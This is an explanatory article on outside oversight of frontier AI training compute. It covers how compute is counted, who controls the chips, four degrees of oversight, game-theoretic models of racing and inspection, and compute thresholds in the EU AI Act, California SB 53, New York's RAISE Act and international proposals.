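# Outside oversight of frontier AI training compute, accepted by the developers who control it

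## Training compute, who controls it, and four degrees of outside oversight

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

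Only a few companies can get enough chips for runs of that size. Researchers and governments have therefore asked whether outsiders should be able to see these runs, check them, approve them or share control of them, and whether the companies would agree. People call all four "oversight", although a company could easily accept one and refuse another.

### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. A training run is one continuous use of a cluster (thousands of chips wired together) to produce or improve such a model.

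In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a software bug, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a finished model, for customers or inside the company, and does not change the parameters.

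For years, pre-training took nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4, after which the leading companies moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), an announcement from the coding-tool maker Cursor, reports that the later training of its model took more compute than the pre-training of the base model, so an overseer who looked only at pre-training would have missed more than half of that model's training compute.

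Cursor has also made it harder to say where a run begins and ends. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop in which the company serves a version of the model to users, turns their reactions into reward signals, updates the parameters, tests the result and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours. Serving users is inference, but it also produces the training data. If each cycle counted as a run, an outsider who had to approve every run would face several a day.

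### Two ways to count

There are two standard methods of estimating training compute, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the correction takes about four more. A model with 10¹² parameters and 2 × 10¹³ tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula is for "dense" models, in which every parameter acts on every token. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, P counts only those.

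The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each, U the share of that peak the chips achieve, and L the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, about that of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip, perform about 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 40% utilisation.

Having both estimates helps an overseer because they draw on different facts. The developer holds the parameter and token counts as trade secrets, but a landlord or an inspector may be able to learn independently what chips a building contains and how long they ran. If a developer's two figures are far apart, at least one of them is wrong. They need not match closely, because the Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate to within 30%. The two worked examples above differ by about 15%.

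Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of training runs at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It assumes that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed and that reinforcement learning achieves less, because the model spends so much of the time generating attempts. At 10% utilisation, the same 100,000 chips would perform only 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same 30 days. Someone who counted the chips and days but assumed 40% utilisation would overstate that run's compute fourfold.

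The total also depends on which compute is counted. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It does not have to count safety evaluations, or experiments that informed its researchers but added nothing to the model itself.

### Why compute is the thing to oversee

A model also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, and an overseer could in principle watch any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for overseeing compute because it is physical. Someone can copy data or an algorithm without the owner noticing, but a large training run is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A chip's owner can also keep other people from using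 it, and chip-hours can be counted. The supply chain is concentrated too. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

All of this depends on compute being necessary for frontier models, as it has been so far. According to the UN brief, the compute used to train frontier systems doubled about every six months for a decade. But Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that better algorithms will let developers do more with less compute, and that a narrow model trained on little compute could still have dangerous capabilities. Overseeing compute therefore covers the most expensive general-purpose models, and small specialised ones need to be handled some other way.

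The company that runs a cluster can easily count its compute, but an outsider may not be able to. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures the companies reported themselves. None had an independent technical means of confirming that a figure was right or that the company had reported every run.

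### Who holds it

Chip makers come first in the chain. Epoch AI estimates that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei provide the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. These companies decide who receives new chips and know how many they have shipped. They lose most of that influence after the sale, because an ordinary chip doesn't report what it computes to its maker. Engineers have proposed chips that measure their own use, but Ansari says the idea still needs research and development.

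The next group is the cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total.

The developers' position depends a good deal on whether they own or rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies that own very large fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's usage at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts different chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's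 AI division (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

When a developer rents compute, a separate company, the cloud provider, operates the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that regulators use the provider in four roles. It can secure models against theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify what customers say about themselves and their runs, and enforce rules by cutting off customers that break them. From billing and hardware data, a provider can probably tell large-scale training from inference, and can work out how much compute a job used. But it cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

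Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company that supplies compute to its own laboratory, so that no company can avoid them by calling its use internal. The records would still not be independent, because when Google's data centres keep records on Google DeepMind, the record keeper and the developer have the same owner.

The training run that produces a finished model is also a small part of a developer's computing. The hypothetical 30-day run on 100,000 H100s would occupy less than 6% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. According to Epoch AI, research and development used only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and inference used the other half. Outsiders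 who oversaw only the final run would leave nearly all of OpenAI's computing unexamined.

### Four degrees of oversight

Three questions separate the degrees of oversight: who knows about a run, who can stop it, and who can start one.

Disclosure means the developer tells an outsider about a training run and the outsider takes the developer's word. In verification, the outsider checks the statement against evidence the developer cannot easily falsify, such as a cloud provider's usage records. Permission lets an outsider refuse, delay or stop a run, for example through licensing. Under joint control, a run cannot start or continue unless several parties act together.

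| Degree | Who knows about the run? | Who can stop it? | Who can start one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer; the outsider has only its word | The developer | The developer |
| Verification | The developer, and an outsider with independent evidence | The developer | The developer |
| Permission | The developer, and an outsider with whatever the rules require | The developer or the outsider | The developer, unless the outsider refuses |
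| Joint control | Every party, as far as their agreement provides | Any party whose consent the run needs | Only the parties together |

Disclosure and verification change what outsiders know but leave every decision with the developer. Requiring permission is a larger step because it lets outsiders overrule the developer about its own training run.

A developer that needs permission to train, such as a licence, still controls the machines, so it can ignore a refusal, start the run and face the penalty afterwards. Under joint control, the developer can't start the run alone, for instance because the cluster works only when several parties have each supplied a digital key. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of multiparty control among the ways to prevent risky training runs.

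A higher row in the table does not automatically include the ones before it. A regulator that licenses training runs based on the developer's own figures provides permission without verification, and the actual run may differ from the one it approved. The UN brief outlines a scheme close to this, in which developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would confirm the notification before granting access to large-scale compute. It is much easier to confirm that a developer has filed a notice than to check whether the notice is accurate.

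### Three hard cases

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX raises the question of whether a cloud provider that can cut off its customer holds permission. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to a securities filing reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). SpaceX also competes with Anthropic and is training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the same sites, according to a passage of the filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, soon described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by the notice period, and said that "we might need it back" if compute became very scarce (CNA, *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*).

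The two companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's October filing, that neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. The price rises to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. In November, Musk still said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

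SpaceX has power over Anthropic, but that power is a poor fit for permission. Ninety days is long enough to complete three 30-day training runs in a row. Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, and could move an important run to their machines. The reported terms cover capacity, money and notice, and give SpaceX no say over any particular run. SpaceX has commercial leverage, which a rival might use to slow a competitor as readily as to improve safety. If a law or contract required SpaceX to withhold chips from any run that a regulator had refused, the regulator would hold permission and SpaceX would enforce its decisions.

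Some auditors may read a developer's training logs and publish the findings, but may not hold up a run. This arrangement is verification if the logs are hard to fake, and closer to disclosure if the auditor works only from documents the company prepared for the purpose. A damning report might well lead a regulator or a large customer to act, and the prospect of one might make the developer more careful, but the developer can still continue the run. The arrangement becomes permission only when someone makes the auditor's approval a condition, as a statute would if it required a clean report before training could begin. If the company may delay or redact what the auditor publishes, the auditor has still verified the run, but the public has to take someone's word for the results.

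A safety committee of the company's own board may be more powerful than either. It can demand any document and halt a run the same day. But if the board can replace the committee's members or rewrite its mandate, it provides no outside oversight, because the company can remove its veto. If a government or an independent foundation appoints the members, and the company can neither dismiss them nor withhold documents from them, the committee counts as an outsider, and its veto means the company needs outside permission. Ordinary independent directors are harder to classify. They may have no other tie to the company, but they owe their duties to it, so it seems safer to count them as insiders unless their mandate clearly obliges them to put someone else's interests first.

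## Why a developer might want its own training runs overseen

A company that lets outsiders examine its training runs, or stop them, gives up secrets and some freedom of action. It might accept that if it has no other way to get its rivals overseen. The argument has five premises:

1. Each developer would rather that all of them held back than that all of them raced.
2. No developer will hold back alone for long.
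3. Oversight lets each developer see that the others are holding back.
4. Training compute is a suitable thing to oversee.
5. Those outside the arrangement will not overtake those inside it.

If all five are true, a developer should accept oversight, provided its rivals accept it too. Holding back could mean doing smaller or later runs rather than stopping, and using the extra time for safety work.

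### Whether developers want everyone to hold back

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing it without halting it. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they didn't mention compute.

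Some of the signatories have a lot of say over what their companies train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, also signed. Schulman commented that the companies should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

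But signing a statement requires very little of a developer. In September Amodei went further and published a plan for slowing down, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division endorsed it within 48 hours. Aditya Sinha, a policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, points out that none of them named a rate. Sinha also reports that a month earlier the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI division had called the President to stop a proposed industry self-regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories. A company in fourth place may well prefer an open race to a slowdown that would keep it there.

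The first premise, that a developer would prefer that everyone hold back, is probably true of the leaders and doubtful for the companies trailing them. The suspicion that leaders only want to protect their position is a reason to have somebody else write the terms, but it doesn't count against the premise, since a leader with that motive also prefers that everyone hold back. Letting inspectors in burdens a company more than endorsing oversight does, so its response to a request for inspection is better evidence of what it wants.

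### Why none holds back alone for long

80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice nonprofit, describes how every week that a company holds back gives its rivals time to release something better and win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI said in its 2025 safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that stops for a month today falls about a month behind, but a rival whose AI systems did all of its research might get several months' worth done in that time.

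*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same pressure as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

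Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. At this level no team gains by changing its safety alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at s = 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. Five teams run an 80% risk. If the two teams dislike each other only half as much (e = 0.5), they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

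Companies sometimes stop on their own, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did for some weeks in 2026. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that the two leaders need nobody's permission to slow down, and that legal liability already gives them reason to prevent misbehaviour. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes for an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous, and no company has offered to fall that far behind its competitors. Liability is also limited, because courts award damages after the harm, and the damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed what any company could pay.

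### When holding back is in a rival's interest

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, drops that assumption. The institute campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, so it has a stake in the answer, but the preprint gives the formulas and anyone can rework them.

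The players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Four quantities decide what they do:

- Δ, the frontrunner's lead in capability.
- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- C, the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1.
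- σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Four kinds of race are possible. In Preemption, both states race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would race if it expected the other to race. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table shows how large C must be for each kind of race to occur, using the preprint's formulas for a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1).

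| Kind of race | Even contest (Δ = 0) | Clear leader (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Subversion | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Safe Harmony | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Oversight helps most in Trust, where two rivals want the same outcome and lack only assurance about each other. In Preemption, inspectors would only confirm that both sides are racing. A smaller prize widens the room for agreement. When W is 0.7, for example, Trust begins at C = 0.8 in an even contest. Nobody can measure C, so governments act on how large they believe it to be. Roussel and colleagues think that belief has been rising since 2023, and cite open letters, polls and the founding of government safety institutes. They note that their model leaves out repeated choices, middle options such as racing with more care, and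 disagreement within a state. Applying the results to companies requires a further assumption, since a company may weigh a worldwide catastrophe differently from a government.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, ruin harms both players equally, whoever causes it. When a player weighs moving first against letting the other go first, that harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so greater fear of catastrophe doesn't change the decision. The two papers differ over whether a player can lower the risk by waiting. Waiting helps only if the other side waits too, so it matters a good deal whether rivals can see what each other is doing.

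### What changes when rivals can see each other

A developer that can observe its rivals can make its own restraint conditional on theirs. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models AI development as a race over many rounds, includes a "conditionally safe" strategy, in which a team takes precautions in the first round and continues only as long as everyone else did so in the previous round. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* expects that companies could similarly de-escalate step by step if they all came to trust the same risk assessments, but calls this fragile because one defection could send everyone back to racing.

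Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team knows its own capability and the other's. At half the enmity, it rises from zero to 42%. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners on safety.

This is a serious objection to publishing everything about a training run. It is a weaker objection to oversight itself, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are and have made no agreement that anyone could check. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium. A sensible overseer would therefore tell the other developers whether a company had kept to its limit, but not how capable its model was. Some of that information would probably still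 leak, since knowing how much compute a rival uses gives a fair idea of what it can build.

Seeing the others also has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose breaking the agreement brings a developer a gain g if nobody notices and a loss L if the overseer catches it, which happens with probability p. Complying brings 0. Cheating is then worth (1 − p) × g − p × L on average, and complying pays when

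p > g / (g + L)

Suppose a developer gains g = 10 from a violation that goes undetected and loses L = 30 from one that is caught. Violating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds g/(g + L), which is 10/40, or 25%. An overseer that caught one violation in three would be good enough. Larger penalties can make up for weak inspection. Raising L to 90, for example, lowers the threshold to 10%. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms-control treaties in general.

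The simple version assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent party. If false alarms are possible, complying becomes less attractive relative to cheating. Suppose a false alarm reduces the developer's payoff by 20 and happens 20% of the time. Complying is then worth −4 instead of 0, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 35%. False alarms are bad for inspectors too, so if they were sure that everyone complied, they would stop checking, and developers would again gain by cheating. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this by committing in advance, publicly and credibly, to how strict the checks will be.

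The formula also treats g as an ordinary sum of money. With g = 1,000 and L = 30, the overseer would have to catch 97% of violations, and even that assumes the cheater can still be punished. A developer that secretly trained a decisively superior system might be beyond the reach of any court or rival by the time anyone found out. L would then be zero, and only guaranteed detection would deter the developer. In this case the timing of detection matters more than its probability, because an overseer who discovers the run in its second week can still stop it.

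Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work with stakes of this size. They consider two powers that have agreed to limit AI development, with chips that help to verify the limits. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. If either one cheats, the agreement collapses into a race, which ends in catastrophe with probability D. Catastrophe and defeat are both worth 0, and victory is worth V. The first to cheat wins with probability q, so cheating does not pay as long as

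V × (1 − D) × q < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest V = 1.5 and D = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating would then make sense only for a power with at least about a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that power's actual chance, q, close to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheat has built up a lead. The result depends heavily on V. If victory is worth 2, cheating makes sense at a 56% chance of winning. The condition also implies that if D exceeds 1 − 1/V, which is a third when V = 1.5, even a power certain to win would comply. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from its own formula.) Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are, since most governments would rather lose to a rival than to a machine.

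### Whether compute is the right thing to watch

The main objection to watching compute, which Sastry and colleagues raise themselves, is that better algorithms let developers do more with less of it. 80,000 Hours compares a compute limit to a limit on a car's fuel, which works until someone builds a more efficient engine. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation begins with a compute threshold but would move to capability thresholds, because the compute needed for dangerous models will probably fall.

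Amodei's essay uses the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped missiles that satellites could count, as a model for limiting AI's self-improvement. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where it is answering users' questions.

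Both points are strong objections to a fixed limit on the final training run, but weaker objections to overseeing compute in general. Researchers find more efficient methods by running experiments, which use chips. AI Futures Project therefore proposes to limit how a company divides up all of its compute. Under one version, at least 70% would serve outside customers and at least 25% would go to safety research whose results the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check the split. The limit would slow efficiency gains but not stop them, because people could still think up improvements without a computer and safety research sometimes makes models more capable too. It would also require outsiders to examine nearly everything the company computes, which is far more than most people mean by overseeing a training run.

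### China and other outsiders

An agreement among American companies does not bind anyone in China. Amodei accepts this and writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him later calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. The size of the lead and how quickly it would shrink therefore matter.

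The gap in computing power is wide, but its exact size is unknown. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026. Two separate methods gave nearly the same figure, but ChinaTalk was confident of it only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, as ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. Chinese companies rent about 1 million of the current total from foreign clouds. The difference is starker at single sites. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports Epoch AI's estimate, based on satellite images, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

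The United States leads China by much less in models than in chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) summarises an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute, which alone should give it a lead of 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's better one.

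If that is right, slowing the leaders also slows those who copy them. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, because there would be no new models to distil and no new algorithms to borrow. It also says that American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so a company that races to superhuman AI may be building it for China as well. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, says that pacing American laboratories would probably slow open models in the rest of the world too, but calls this speculation.

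Opponents answer that a country that loses its lead may not regain it. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. This could happen if automated research makes progress compound, because the first country to have it would pull further ahead every month, and a rival that resumed at full speed might never close the gap. AI Futures Project assumes that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But Washington would have to notice in time, which would be hard when estimates of China's compute could be wrong by a factor of ten.

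People disagree about whether a lead in models would be decisive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in one technology turns into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. In the Leuven model, this disagreement is about the value of W. Believing that the winner takes everything means setting W at its maximum, where agreement is hardest.

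There is also a danger that no lead will ever seem large enough. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead as large as possible, and his essay asks the government to stop selling powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese government's response. By the Leuven formulas, a wider lead lets the frontrunner pause without trusting anyone, but the laggard joins only if it thinks losing control would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, compared with 1.6 times in an even contest. Chip controls might therefore give American companies time to slow down while making China less likely to follow them. They can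 also hold back countries outside the rivalry, as Sinha notes of India.

The fifth premise therefore seems safe to assume only for a limited time. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could slow down for at most a year or so if China did not regulate its own developers, but that an international agreement might allow a slowdown of years and potentially decades.

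## Deciding which training runs are covered

Students and small companies carry out too many training runs for anyone to oversee them all, and hardly any of those runs could do serious harm. An oversight scheme therefore needs a threshold above which its rules apply. Some thresholds trigger a duty, such as filing a report, and others are caps that no run may exceed. A trigger can be set lower than a cap, because an unnecessary report wastes only some paperwork, while a cap that is too low stops useful models.

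A threshold can be based on training compute, cluster speed, the model's capability, or the developer's size or spending. A developer has to plan a large run's compute in advance, so it knows the rough figure before training starts. An overseer can apply a limit on cluster speed, in FLOP/s, even earlier, because the speed is fixed when the cluster is built, but this limit also covers clusters that only serve customers. Capability is closest to what people are worried about, but a developer can't measure it until the model is at least partly trained. Revenue and spending are easy to audit, but they identify companies rather than individual runs.

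### Thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, used two of these measures. Developers had to tell the US government about any run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of clusters with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, had to report the clusters' location and size. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might help someone make a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Senate bill published by GovInfo reuses the 10²⁰ cluster figure to define a "covered data center".

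The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can contest the presumption and argue that its model should be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of what it can do, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains.

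California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026 and returned to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statute's text as reproduced by CounselStack. The law covers a developer as soon as it begins a run that it intends to take past the threshold. Every such developer must publish a report on a new model's uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

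New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. Large developers must register with the state and regularly submit summaries of the risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. They must report most critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little compared with the cost of a frontier run.

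In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set a national threshold, also at 10²⁶. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes two higher tiers based on AI spending over the previous 36 months. The bill's sponsors introduced it in July 2026 and by late November were rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

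| Rule | Compute line | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological data) | Clusters of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Designation by capability | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for extra duties | In force since January 2026 |
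| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million for extra duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and AI spending for extra duties | Bill before Congress |

None of the existing laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. They use the threshold only to determine who must disclose, test and report.

### Thresholds in proposals

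Researchers who want an international agreement have proposed caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure: *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al.), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

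| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring above | Prohibition above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for later training) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, 10²⁵ in three days, 10²⁶ in a month and 10²⁷ in nine and a half months. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two lower caps would prohibit another run of that size, while the two higher ones would allow a run twice as large.

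Limiting a cluster's speed makes it take longer to reach the compute cap. Under Aguirre's proposal, the largest legal cluster is the one in this example, which would need more than nine months. Miotti and colleagues allow a tenth of that speed, so a cluster at their limit would need almost eight years. An inspector who missed the first weeks of a forbidden run would still have plenty of time to find it. However, these limits would also apply to large clusters used only for inference, unless the agreement exempted them.

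### What a compute line misses

The main trouble with any fixed figure is algorithmic progress. Suppose developers halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, roughly the pace that Epoch AI estimated for language models in 2024. Take a model as capable as one that needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. Two years contain three halvings, so a developer could then train its equal with

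5 × 10²⁶ / 2³ = 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is below the American threshold of 10²⁶, so the developer would have no obligations under it. The model would remain above the EU's threshold for nearly two more years. These results depend on how quickly the required compute falls. If each halving took a year, the same model would need 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP after two years and would still be covered under both thresholds.

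When Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined SB 53, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's latest models did not, although a US government testing centre had found them much easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Distillation makes models below the threshold easier to build. An early version of New York's bill, on the New York State Senate website, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of how much compute its own training used.

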